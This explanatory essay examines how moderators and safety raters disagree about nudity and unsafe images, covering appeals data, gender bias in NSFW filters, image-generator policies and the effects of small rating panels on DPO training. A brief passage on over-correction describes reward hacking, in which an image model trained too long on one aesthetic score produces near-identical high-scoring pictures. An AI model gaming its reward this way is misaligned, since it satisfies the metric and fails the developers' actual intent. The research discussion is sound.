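Moderators can agree with one another and still misapply a policy. The Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) concerned two videos that women had filmed of men harassing them on buses. In the Indian case, a news organisation had posted the video to draw attention to women's safety. Moderators found that it broke the rules, and further reviewers, Meta's policy specialists and whoever heard the appeal all agreed. When the Board took the case, Meta decided that they had all been wrong and that an exception for raising awareness applied.

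Meta reserves that exception for cases that ordinary moderators escalate to specialists, who could have used it here but did not. The Board also found that Meta's internal guidance on the Brazilian video was stricter than its public policy, so moderators who followed the guidance could contradict the policy.

### What audits of moderators measure

Companies check moderators by having someone else review a sample of their decisions. In 2019, the journalist Casey Newton reported that senior staff at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix did this every week, with a target of 95% accuracy. Accuracy was the share of reviewed decisions on which the reviewer agreed with the moderator.

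An audit that compares moderators' decisions with the company's reading of its own policy can find a careless moderator or a confusing clause. It can't show whether the public agrees with the policy.

Published error rates also depend on what a company divides the errors by. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Most of those items were presumably never at risk of removal. Suppose people post 100 billion items, Meta removes 150 million of them, and half of the removals are mistakes. The mistakes are then 0.075% of everything posted, which is consistent with Meta's figure. The true share of removals that are mistakes may be far lower than half, but readers cannot calculate it from this figure.

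The same report also shows how much measured nudity depends on the raters. Meta estimates how common nudity is on Instagram by having reviewers label a sample of content. Its estimate rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. The new labels may well be more accurate, but the reviewers already had a detailed written rule before the retraining, and there is no sign that the pictures changed.

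### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle content, gives outsiders more information. According to the European Commission, platforms must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year. Users can also challenge decisions. The Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million of them in two years. That total covers all kinds of decisions about content and accounts, so it shows little about nudity.

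*From Reports to Reality* (2025) sets out a method for checking whether the figures in Instagram's reports are consistent, both within a single report and across reports. Consistent figures would make the error rates more credible, but moderators could still be applying the rules inconsistently.

Users who remain dissatisfied can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms, mostly Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre's staff look at the content and decide whether the platform followed its own policy, with some reference to human rights. Of the disputes they had to decide about removed content, more involved nudity than any other reason for removal.

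| Platform's reason for removal | Removals reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 100 | 65% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 48% |
| Hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Harassment and bullying | 40 | 43% |

Staff also reviewed 18 cases in which a platform had left up content reported for nudity or sex, and they overturned the decision in 11. Platforms were evidently making mistakes both when they removed content and when they left it up.

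In one of the 229 removals, Facebook took down a photograph by a Czech artist who photographs nudes, even though the artist had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe recommended that Meta restore the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the artist complained.

The table shows no lower success rate for appeals about nudity than for appeals about hate, although raters in the studies described earlier agreed more about nudity. But appeals are a poor way to look for a difference, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. A reversal rate near 50% is compatible with almost any error rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 pictures for nudity and 300 of the removals are wrong. If 100 of the people whose pictures were wrongly removed appeal, along with 100 of the others, half of the appeals will succeed although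 only 3% of the removals were mistaken.

Platforms also influenced the sample. In about two-thirds of the disputes over removed content, they did not give Appeals Centre Europe the content, so its staff ruled for the user by default. The table leaves those rulings out. Its percentages are too low if platforms were slower to hand over embarrassing mistakes. There may be no bias if the platforms were mainly disorganised.

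Meta's own figure for an earlier period was lower. Between April and June 2022, it restored 21% of the Instagram posts it had removed for nudity when users appealed. The Oversight Board, which reported this, also cites a study by Witt, Suzor and Huggins in which up to 22% of Instagram's removals of images of women's bodies appeared to be mistakes. These figures do not confirm each other, although they are close, because the first is a share of appeals and the second is a share of removals.

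The amount of enforcement can also change quickly. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish publication on platform transparency, cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies and approach. The figure covers all content, not only nudity. A developer using removals as labels would need to know which year they came from.

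### Automatic filters

Platforms and developers also use filters to detect images that are NSFW ("not safe for work"), a tag that usually means sexual content but can include violence. Such a filter typically scores each picture and flags it if the score passes a threshold. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three such filters that researchers had used to clean training data or check generated pictures.

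The three filters work differently. NSFW-CNN is a neural network that sorts pictures into five categories, including "porn" and "neutral", and flags a picture if its "porn" score exceeds 0.7. The other two start from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as comparable lists of numbers. CLIP-classifier was trained on about 242,000 pictures to turn these numbers into an NSFW score. CLIP-distance, which needs no training, compares a picture with 17 undisclosed concepts and flags the picture if it is too close to any of them. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with this filter, which replaces a flagged picture with a black one.

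Leu and colleagues ran the filters on photographs of people from two collections, GCC and MSCOCO. GCC's pictures were gathered automatically from the web, while MSCOCO's show everyday scenes. The researchers treated every photograph as safe, so any picture a filter flagged counted as a false positive. Of the pictures with people, they used only those in which everyone appeared to be the same gender, and they added 11,685 pictures without people for comparison.

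| Filter | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO | No people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

(The study prints a rate of 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on pictures without people, but it also says that the filter flagged 10 of the 11,685, which is 0.09%.)

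CLIP-classifier flagged women in the web photographs 28 times as often as men, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Many of the women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. The gap was much smaller for the other two filters, and CLIP-distance showed almost none on MSCOCO. Filters, like raters, therefore don't share one standard. In the web photographs, CLIP-distance flagged far fewer women than CLIP-classifier but six times as many men.

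These errors would skew a training set further towards pictures of men. The web photographs contained 1.75 times as many pictures of men as of women. If a developer removed everything CLIP-classifier flagged, the ratio would rise to about 2.1 before any rater had expressed a preference.

Leu and colleagues mapped the parts of each picture that contributed most to its filter score. CLIP-classifier relied heavily on faces, especially women's. In one picture, it focused on a woman's face although a much more exposed man stood beside her. CLIP-distance flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, probably because they resemble one of its undisclosed concepts.

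The false positive rates assume that every photograph was safe, and "safe" is an evaluative label too. Leu and colleagues say that the web collection may contain more NSFW-like pictures, and they describe some of the flagged ones as having a more sexually explicit tone. A strict rater might agree with the filter about a few of the pictures of women. Such pictures are unlikely to make up nearly a fifth of the total for women, given the sports and meals shown, but the true false positive rate could be somewhat below 18.5%.

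The audit also did not test how often the filters miss explicit pictures, so a filter that never flagged anything would have got a perfect score. Some of the difference between the filters may therefore reflect how cautious each one is. Leu and colleagues left out a test for misses because they lacked reliable collections of explicit pictures and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping them. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, did test for misses, using 36,000 generated images designed to expose failures. The filters misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content.

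Researchers who tested three NSFW filters on artistic nudes found bias by gender and artistic style. A method that used text as well as the image did better, which fits the Brazilian poster, where the words made the difference. Even with better filters, somebody still has to decide whether a nude by a famous painter is acceptable, and Meta and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, have decided differently.

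### What image generators allow

Midjourney has told users in its guidelines to avoid nudity and sexual imagery altogether. Google has a narrower ban in its generative AI policy, which covers content made for pornography or sexual gratification, and it may make exceptions for art, education, documentaries and science. In February 2025, OpenAI similarly barred its models from producing erotica in its Model Spec, which describes how they should behave, except where the context made it appropriate, as in scientific, historical or creative work.

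During 2025 some companies became more permissive about sexual content and others became stricter. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its technology in July. In August, xAI gave Grok's image tool a "spicy" mode that could produce partial nudity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, but OpenAI missed that date. In January 2026, X restricted what Grok could do with pictures of real people, after the scandal over its use to undress women in photos.

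Under these rules, a request for a tasteful nude of an imaginary adult would have been prohibited at Midjourney, arguable at Google and OpenAI, and allowed in Grok's spicy mode. The companies' engineers had access to much the same research on what people find offensive, but the companies had different customers and tolerated different levels of risk, neither of which is a property of the image.

There is more agreement about consent. The Oversight Board reports that the EU has agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. That would set a common minimum standard for images of real people and leave each company to decide how to treat images of imaginary people.

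### The case for arbitrary lines

Platforms can reply that much of this criticism asks for the impossible. Meta told the Oversight Board that its nudity policy is not ultimately based on public morals, because moral standards differ so widely across cultures that they "would not be implementable at scale". Moderators in different countries cannot each apply local taste to a post that the whole world can see, but they can all check whether it shows a nipple. Any such line will look silly in some cases, as the minimum age for buying alcohol does the day before someone reaches it, but people can find out in advance where the line is.

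This is a good argument for rules based on what a moderator can see, but a weaker defence of Meta's actual policy, because many of the policy's distinctions are not visible. A moderator can't tell from a picture whether a nipple belongs to someone who identifies as non-binary, or whether a nude woman agreed to be shown. Even the visible distinctions did not protect the Czech photographer, who had followed the rule exactly.

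Simplifying the policy would also cause problems. If Meta dropped the exceptions, moderators would probably agree more often, but breast cancer charities would lose their posts. If it dropped the ban, people who don't want to see nudity would see more of it, and Meta would need another way to catch intimate pictures shared without consent. Catching these pictures is one of its stated reasons for removing sexual images by default. The Oversight Board suggested relying more on age limits, warning screens and users' own settings, which let a platform treat the same picture differently for different users. Deleting the picture does not allow this.

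## What happens when a model is trained on the safety labels of a few people?

A model trained on a few people's safety labels learns which images those people consider unsafe and applies their judgment to prompts they never saw. It can also learn preferences they didn't mean to teach. The choice of labellers hardly matters when the unwanted feature is something everyone recognises, such as a watermark, and a few minutes of labelling by one person can be enough. For images people disagree about, the result depends on who labelled them.

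### Two people and 10,000 pictures

Yang and colleagues ran their two-person safety experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 14 short prompts. These included "sexy pose", "artistic body", "ambiguous beauty" and "whispers of desire", which could produce either ordinary or NSFW pictures. In each of ten rounds, the model made 1,000 pictures, seven at a time from the same prompt and the same starting noise. One person tagged the unsafe ones and another double-checked. The researchers then used D3PO, their version of DPO, to adjust the model to favour the untagged pictures, and the adjusted model made the pictures for the next round.

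The share of safe pictures rose during training. The researchers plot the rise without stating percentages and report that the finished model consistently produced safe pictures, even for the suggestive prompts.

Two raters' labels can evidently change what a model produces. It is less clear whether anyone else would call the results safe, because Yang and colleagues don't mention a separate scorer. If the same two raters also scored the model, the curve shows how well it learned to satisfy them. The appendix lists the prompts but doesn't report how often the raters agreed or define "unsafe" in a way that another pair could apply.

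The double-check probably caught misclicks, but it added no independent opinion if the checker could see the tags. The researchers could find more raters when they thought the task needed them. To match pictures to prompts, 16 raters compared pictures for 4,000 prompts in every round, and five more people judged the finished model.

Each tag can also count several times. Suppose training matches each tagged picture in a set of seven with every untagged one. If the rater tags none, the set produces no pairs and the model learns nothing from it, but one tag produces six pairs, all of which train the model to treat that picture as the worse one. A single doubtful tag in a set of acceptable pictures therefore has more influence than the rater might expect.

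### One rater's taste in mountains

In *HERO*, Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to get similar results from far fewer labels. A rater sorts each batch of pictures into good and bad and picks the single best one. A small network learns to place the good pictures close to the best one and the bad pictures further away. Each picture's reward is its similarity to the best one, so the scores for the whole batch depend on one person's favourite. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good pictures.

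To reduce nudity, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion on one prompt, "sexy", with about 500 labels. They then tested it on the 14 prompts from the D3PO experiment, which the rater had never labelled, and the share of safe pictures rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. Some of this large improvement may come from the starting noise, which they reused in the test along with the retrained model. Like the earlier team, they don't say who decided which pictures were safe.

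A rater's incidental tastes can spread to new prompts in the same way. In an experiment by Hiranaka and colleagues, two raters each trained a model on the prompt "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window". The written criteria for a good picture covered the window, the train and the rails, but did not specify the season. One rater preferred green scenery and the other preferred snow. When the researchers asked both models for a hiker watching mountains from the top of a hill, each model produced the scenery its rater had preferred.

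They present this as a success because they wanted to let people personalise a model, and it is one for someone training a model for their own use. But a safety rater's tastes would reach users who never chose that rater. A rater who tags pictures of heavily made-up women slightly more readily than others do might teach the model to avoid lipstick, and nobody reading the safety rate would notice. The mountain example consists of sample pictures from two raters, so it shows that taste can carry over but not how often it does.

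The raters in this study spent about half a second on each good-or-bad decision. At that speed, one person could label all 10,000 pictures from the D3PO experiment in under an hour and a half, and five people could each label the full set in about seven hours of combined work. The cost of labour is therefore a weak reason to stop at two raters, though sparing people from unpleasant pictures is a better one.

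### When a few raters are enough

Small panels work best on targets that people rarely disagree about. In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) removed five kinds of unwanted feature from generated pictures and did all the labelling themselves.

| Unwanted feature | Labelling effort | Share of pictures before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
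| A stroke through a handwritten 7 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in pictures of a fish, the tench | 3 minutes at most | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Stray text in pictures of people | 5 minutes at most | 23.7% | 1.24% |
| "Broken" bedrooms | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |

They trained a small reward model to predict whether a picture was acceptable and used its predictions to steer the denoising, leaving the image model itself unchanged. Training the reward model took between 10 and 100 examples of the unwanted feature, depending on the task.

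Yoon and colleagues argue that they did not need outside raters because their criteria were concrete and left little ambiguity. This is convincing for watermarks, where a second rater would have added almost nothing. Bedroom images were harder to label because people could disagree about which ones were broken, so the researchers wrote down a definition first. None of the five targets was nudity, although the paper mentions unrequested nudity as an example of the problem it addresses.

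Where the unwanted feature was rare, they trained five reward models and multiplied their scores, so a picture scored well only if all five models rated it highly. But all five learned from the same team's labels, so if the team had an unusual idea of a broken bedroom, the models would probably all learn it.

Training on a few people's labels can also work better than training on a very large number of people's answers to a different question. Hiranaka and colleagues trained a model for the train-window prompt with PickScore, a reward model based on 584,000 choices between pairs of pictures, and the share of successful pictures fell from 41.2% to 37.5%. They suspect this happened because most people prefer a landscape without a window frame in the way. Their own method, which used one rater for each training run, reached 99.5%, though each rater also judged the pictures from their own run.

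People can label visible genitals more consistently than a "seductive" pose, which makes them closer to a watermark as a target for removal. Even so, the colleagues who labelled nudity for the RISE study agreed only moderately. The case for using a small panel is therefore good for plainly explicit images and gets weaker as images become more suggestive than explicit.

### What a larger panel changes

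Suppose 60% of people would call a picture unsafe. One rater chosen at random will call it unsafe with probability 0.6. With three raters, the chance that all three call it unsafe is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. A majority of the three therefore calls the picture unsafe with probability 0.648. The same calculation works for larger panels.

| Share of people who call the picture unsafe | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
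|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Three raters are nearly always enough to get the majority's verdict on a picture that 90% of people reject, but if only 60% reject it, a majority vote of five raters still gives the minority's verdict about a third of the time. In the 60% case, using five raters instead of one costs five times as much and raises the chance of matching the majority by only eight percentage points.

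Two raters who disagree have no majority, so their labels depend heavily on the rule for settling disagreements. Suppose two independent raters judge the picture that 60% of raters would call unsafe. They will label it unsafe 84% of the time if one objection is enough, but only 36% of the time if both must object. Yang and colleagues do not say what happened when the checker disagreed with a tag. With such a small panel, the choice of rule could affect the labels of disputed pictures more than adding several raters would.

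These calculations assume that the developer draws raters at random from everyone whose opinion matters. Suppose instead that the population has two groups, and that 20% of one group and 80% of the other would call the picture unsafe. The chance that a majority of five raters will label it unsafe is 6% if all five come from the lenient group and 94% if all five come from the strict group. With three lenient raters and two strict ones, the chance is 35%. Replacing one lenient rater with a strict one raises it to 65%.

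Hiring more people from the lenient group reduces noise but not bias, which makes a biased label look more reliable. With 25 of them, the panel will call the picture unsafe less than 0.1% of the time, and a second lenient panel would almost certainly reach the same verdict. Half the population might still reject the label.

Groups as far apart as 20% and 80% are probably rare. In DIVE, for example, most disagreement was between people in the same demographic group. If the two rates were 45% and 55%, a majority of five raters would call the picture unsafe 41% of the time with raters from one group and 59% with raters from the other, so chance would still matter more than the choice of group. With 101 raters, the figures would be 16% and 84%. Individual quirks are therefore the main concern for a developer with a very small panel, but where the raters come from matters more as the panel grows.

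### What DPO does with a split vote

Preference training usually assumes that each picture has a single hidden score, called its reward, and that people are more likely to choose the picture with the higher one. The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers picture A to picture B is

P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Rearranging this gives

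r_A − r_B = log(P / (1 − P))

If 60% of people prefer A, the gap between the rewards is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is 2.20 if 90% prefer A and 4.60 if 99% do, but no finite gap would make the choice unanimous.

DPO converts these rewards into probabilities of producing each picture. Suppose a developer wants to raise the average reward but also penalises the model, with strength β, for moving away from a reference copy. The best model under those terms gives each picture a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), where π_ref is the reference copy's probability of producing it. If π is the new model's probability, then

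r = β × log(π / π_ref) + a constant

The constant is the same for any two pictures made from one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The reward gap implied by the new model is therefore

d = β × log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β × log(π(B) / π_ref(B))

If the rater preferred A, the DPO loss for that pair is −log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

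Suppose 100 people label the same pair and 60 choose A. The average loss is −0.6 × log σ(d) − 0.4 × log σ(−d), which is lowest when σ(d) is 0.6 and the gap d is 0.41. A larger gap raises the average loss, because the loss on the 40 labels for B grows by more than the loss on the 60 labels for A falls.

If only one person labels the pair and chooses A, the loss is −log σ(d). It keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Training treats the single label as certain, and the 40% of people who would have chosen B have no effect on it.

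Having only one label per pair matters less if a different person labels each pair. If 100 members of the public each label a similar pair, with one picture of a bikini and one of a summer dress, about 60 will favour the dress and 40 the bikini. A model that learns what the pairs have in common will learn roughly how strongly the public prefers the dress, even though it never saw two labels for the same pair. If one rater labels all 100 pairs and always chooses the dress, the labels no longer show that people disagree. A developer therefore learns more about disputed pictures by dividing the same number of labels among many people than by having one person do them all.

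A careless rater can do less harm than a careful one with unusual standards. If the careless rater clicks the wrong picture 10% of the time at random, the gap for clear cases shrinks to about 2.20 but still favours the right picture. The careful rater's labels all push the model towards the unusual standard.

The strength of the penalty, β, also affects how far training moves the model. Yang and colleagues list a β of 0.1 for tests with automatic scores. At that value, a reward gap of 0.41 means that A has become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable relative to B as it was in the reference copy. Even an accurate record of a 60/40 split can therefore move a model a long way.

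The reference copy is meant to limit this movement, but in the safety experiment each round's model became the reference for the next. The penalty therefore limited only how far the model moved within a round, and the effect of the raters' preferences could accumulate over ten rounds. If people kept splitting 60/40 on the same two kinds of picture, a second round trained to the optimum would multiply the ratio by 58 again, to more than 3,300, though real training stops well short of that.

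The Bradley-Terry model has a single reward for each picture, so even with many raters per pair it cannot distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. If half the population strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B, the vote is 50/50 and the gap between their rewards is zero, as it would be if nobody cared which picture they got.

### Training on different groups' labels

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on who labelled its training data. The study used text, not images. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, scoring them on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train separate versions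 of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

| Whose ratings | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's compared with men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White raters' compared with Black raters' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. A developer who cares only about average toxicity would gain more from training on anybody's ratings than from choosing whose ratings to use.

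Models seem to do worse on the qualities their raters judged leniently. Men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced more toxic answers. Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers than liberal and White raters did, and models trained on conservative or Black raters' ratings showed less of it. Perhaps ratings from people who are already satisfied with an answer change the model less.

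These results don't show that one group's labels are better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but they still reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. People within each group also often disagreed about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

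The effects did not spread from one quality to another. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings rather than men's did not significantly change emotional awareness. This is somewhat reassuring after the snowy mountains example, in which a rater's taste in scenery spread from one prompt to another. However, testing one other quality would miss most incidental tastes.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. About three people had rated each answer. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, and training on the average rating for each answer lowered it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with a majority vote and 0.146 with one rater's score for each answer. Training only on answers on which all raters agreed lowered toxicity by just 0.039.

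The amount of data may explain some of this. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so a rule that requires consensus discards most of them. With three raters and a five-point scale, many answers may also have had no majority. But averaging and choosing one rater both leave one score per answer, and averaging worked much better, which suggests that the other raters' opinions contained useful information.

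### Over-correction

A model can also apply a correct label too widely. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion to score well with reward models based largely on human preferences between pictures. People tend to like rich detail, and the trained model produced detailed pictures even when a prompt asked for a simple drawing. In another test, they trained the model with only the names of 45 common animals as prompts, and it applied the style it learned to other subjects.

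An image model trained for too long on a single aesthetic score began making nearly the same high-scoring picture each time. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way the developer did not want.

None of these experiments was about safety, but safety labels could have similar effects. Raters who reject nudity in response to "sexy pose" have not judged a diagram of a breast examination or a copy of a Renaissance painting. A model trained on their tags might add clothes to the figures in those images too. The D3PO and HERO studies report no test of such prompts. Their main measure, the safety rate, would not reveal the problem, because a model could score 100% by producing harmless images that ignore the prompt.

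Yoon and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. They measure how many of the remaining pictures are acceptable, but judge only by eye whether the model still produces the full variety of acceptable pictures. Hiranaka and colleagues did measure variety in their tasks with roses, cats and mountains, and found that it usually fell slightly.

A larger panel would not necessarily prevent over-correction, because the reward models that led to unwanted detail had learned from many people. Their labels lacked coverage of prompts where the preferred feature was wrong. Clark and colleagues found that scaling down the changes to the model after training weakened the correction, and that this worked better than stopping early or penalising movement away from the original model. Someone still has to decide how much correction is enough, and a strict rater and a lenient one would choose different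 settings.

### Where newer methods get their labels

The small image experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and methods for general image preferences now use far more labels. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. The dataset behind the reward model ImageReward has 137,000 comparisons, and the HPSv2 dataset has 798,090 choices. Researchers who adapted DPO to a larger version of Stable Diffusion used more than 851,000 pairs from the public Pick-a-Pic collection.

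Several methods from 2025 and 2026 collect no new human labels during training. For each prompt, the image model makes a group of pictures, a reward model scores them, and training makes the pictures with above-average scores more probable. In other work, a model that interprets both pictures and text replaces the human rater. Lamba and colleagues warn that the quality and bias of that model then become central concerns.

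Most of these labels record which picture people like better, and the survey treats safety as a separate requirement that general preferences may not capture. A person who picks the more attractive of two pictures might be picking the more revealing one. Some researchers therefore train models with a separate safety reward, but someone still has to label or define what counts as unsafe.

Small panels remain common in safety research. In 2026, Leng and colleagues used two raters, and members of the RISE team labelled pictures themselves, though both teams published how far their raters agreed.

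An automatic judge can also spread one standard much further than a rater could, because many developers can use the same judge. If a developer used the most lopsided filter in Leu and colleagues' audit as a safety reward, they would be training an image model to avoid ordinary pictures of women without asking anyone whether those pictures were unsafe.

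## What can developers do when raters disagree about safety?

How a developer should respond to disagreement depends on its cause. If raters have misread the instructions, hiring more of them mostly adds more misreadings. If they understand the rule but hold different values, clearer wording helps only by telling them whose values to apply.

### Finding out why raters disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by mistakes about the task, by vague rules and by differences in values. Developers can train raters better to reduce mistakes, and they can rewrite vague rules. When raters' values differ, developers have to decide whose view should count. The last two causes overlap, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

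Asking raters to explain every label takes time, and people often explain their own decisions wrongly. The researchers instead infer each rater's implicit policy from the labels alone. They had GPT-4o list the safety-related words and phrases in a large set of texts and merged them into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then records which concepts each text contains. For each rater, a simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead that person to answer "unsafe". Comparing two raters' models shows what only one of them objects to.

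In a test of the method, GPT-4o labeled texts once as "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and once as "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. The fitted models recovered the difference. For five AI raters, the models predicted 71% to 83% of labels correctly. On one of the two datasets, though, the version built from explicit rules identified only 48% to 62% of the texts the AI raters had called unsafe.

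Oesterling and colleagues studied 123 people who had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some misunderstood the task and consistently objected to what the user had said. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't cover either case. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject, Millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe.

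The study covers only text. For images, a similar model might show whether a rater rejected the picture of the secretary on a table because of her skirt or because of the stereotype. But it would need many labels from each person, and the DIVE raters labelled only about 50 pictures each. The method also assumes that no concept can make an item safer. This assumption fits instructions for making weapons better than nudity, since a medical setting can make a nude picture acceptable. A developer could treat "nipple outside a medical setting" as one concept, but would have to think of such exceptions in advance.

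Knowing what a rater objects to doesn't tell developers why. A rater who rejects every bare shoulder may have misread the policy or may disapprove of bare shoulders, and a short conversation could show which. Showing raters the same pictures again helps identify carelessness. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), 19 people rated items in both phases of a study. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier ratings at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

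Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules found only in underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so that the combined policy covers anything that any group finds harmful. This would protect minorities whose objections the majority would outvote. But the method only adds objections, so each new group can make the policy stricter and never more lenient. A developer who did this for images could end up banning whatever any group dislikes.

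### More raters or more images?

With a budget of 2,500 labels, developers could collect one opinion on each of 2,500 pictures or 25 opinions on each of 100. Several studies have used simulations to find the better split for testing models. The simulations generate artificial ratings that resemble real ones, along with the outputs of two imaginary models. One model matches human opinion as well as possible, and the other does the same but with some random errors added. The researchers then check whether a statistical test identifies the better model.

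*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, to detect a difference in how closely models matched people's average scores. Most safety studies collect far fewer ratings than that.

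Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that much smaller budgets could be enough if the developer divided them well between the number of items and the number of raters per item. The best division depended on whether the developer wanted to match the majority's verdict or the full spread of votes. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to detect the difference, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

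| What people rated | Matching the majority: total ratings | Raters per item | Matching the spread of votes: total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

When a developer compares two models by their majority verdicts, one rater per item works well, partly because with many votes per item the weaker model's random errors cancel out too, and the two models' verdicts start to look alike. Comparing the spread of votes takes many raters per item, because the developer has to measure each spread.

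The larger numbers of raters are impractical for image safety. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight items, and eight pictures can't represent nudity, gore, stereotypes and everything else in a safety policy. The best number of raters also depends on the statistic. For the same three datasets, the confidence intervals for the spread of votes were narrowest with five to seven raters. Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks* that one to five raters are often too few, and that developers who want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten.

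These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but in practice each rater labels many items, and a strict rater affects the ratings of all of them. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, the best number of raters for the chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100 per item on two measures of the spread of votes. For toxic comments that people had rated in batches, the number of ratings needed to compare majority verdicts rose from 500 to 2,500.

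Some evidence, however, favors collecting one rating on each of many items over several ratings on each of a few. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating a set of documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. Homan and colleagues also cite earlier arguments for using single labels on more items in training data.

The two findings are compatible if training and testing need different kinds of labeling. A developer could divide the training pictures among many people, with one label per picture, and have ten or more people rate each picture in a smaller test set. Having two people label everything would provide neither a wide range of raters nor many ratings per picture.

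### Sending on the disputed images

A developer can also start with a few raters and send only the pictures they disagree about to a larger, more varied panel. In the Adversarial Nibbler data, five policy raters split on 1,143 of the 5,219 pictures. Having 20 more people rate only those would bring the total to about 49,000 ratings, compared with about 130,000 if 25 people rated every picture.

This plan can fail because a small panel may agree by chance. If 40% of people would call a picture unsafe, three random raters will all give the same verdict 28% of the time, and the picture won't reach the larger panel. The problem is worse if the three raters have similar backgrounds. A developer should therefore also send the larger panel a random sample of the undisputed pictures and count how many of those verdicts it overturns.

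### Keeping the votes

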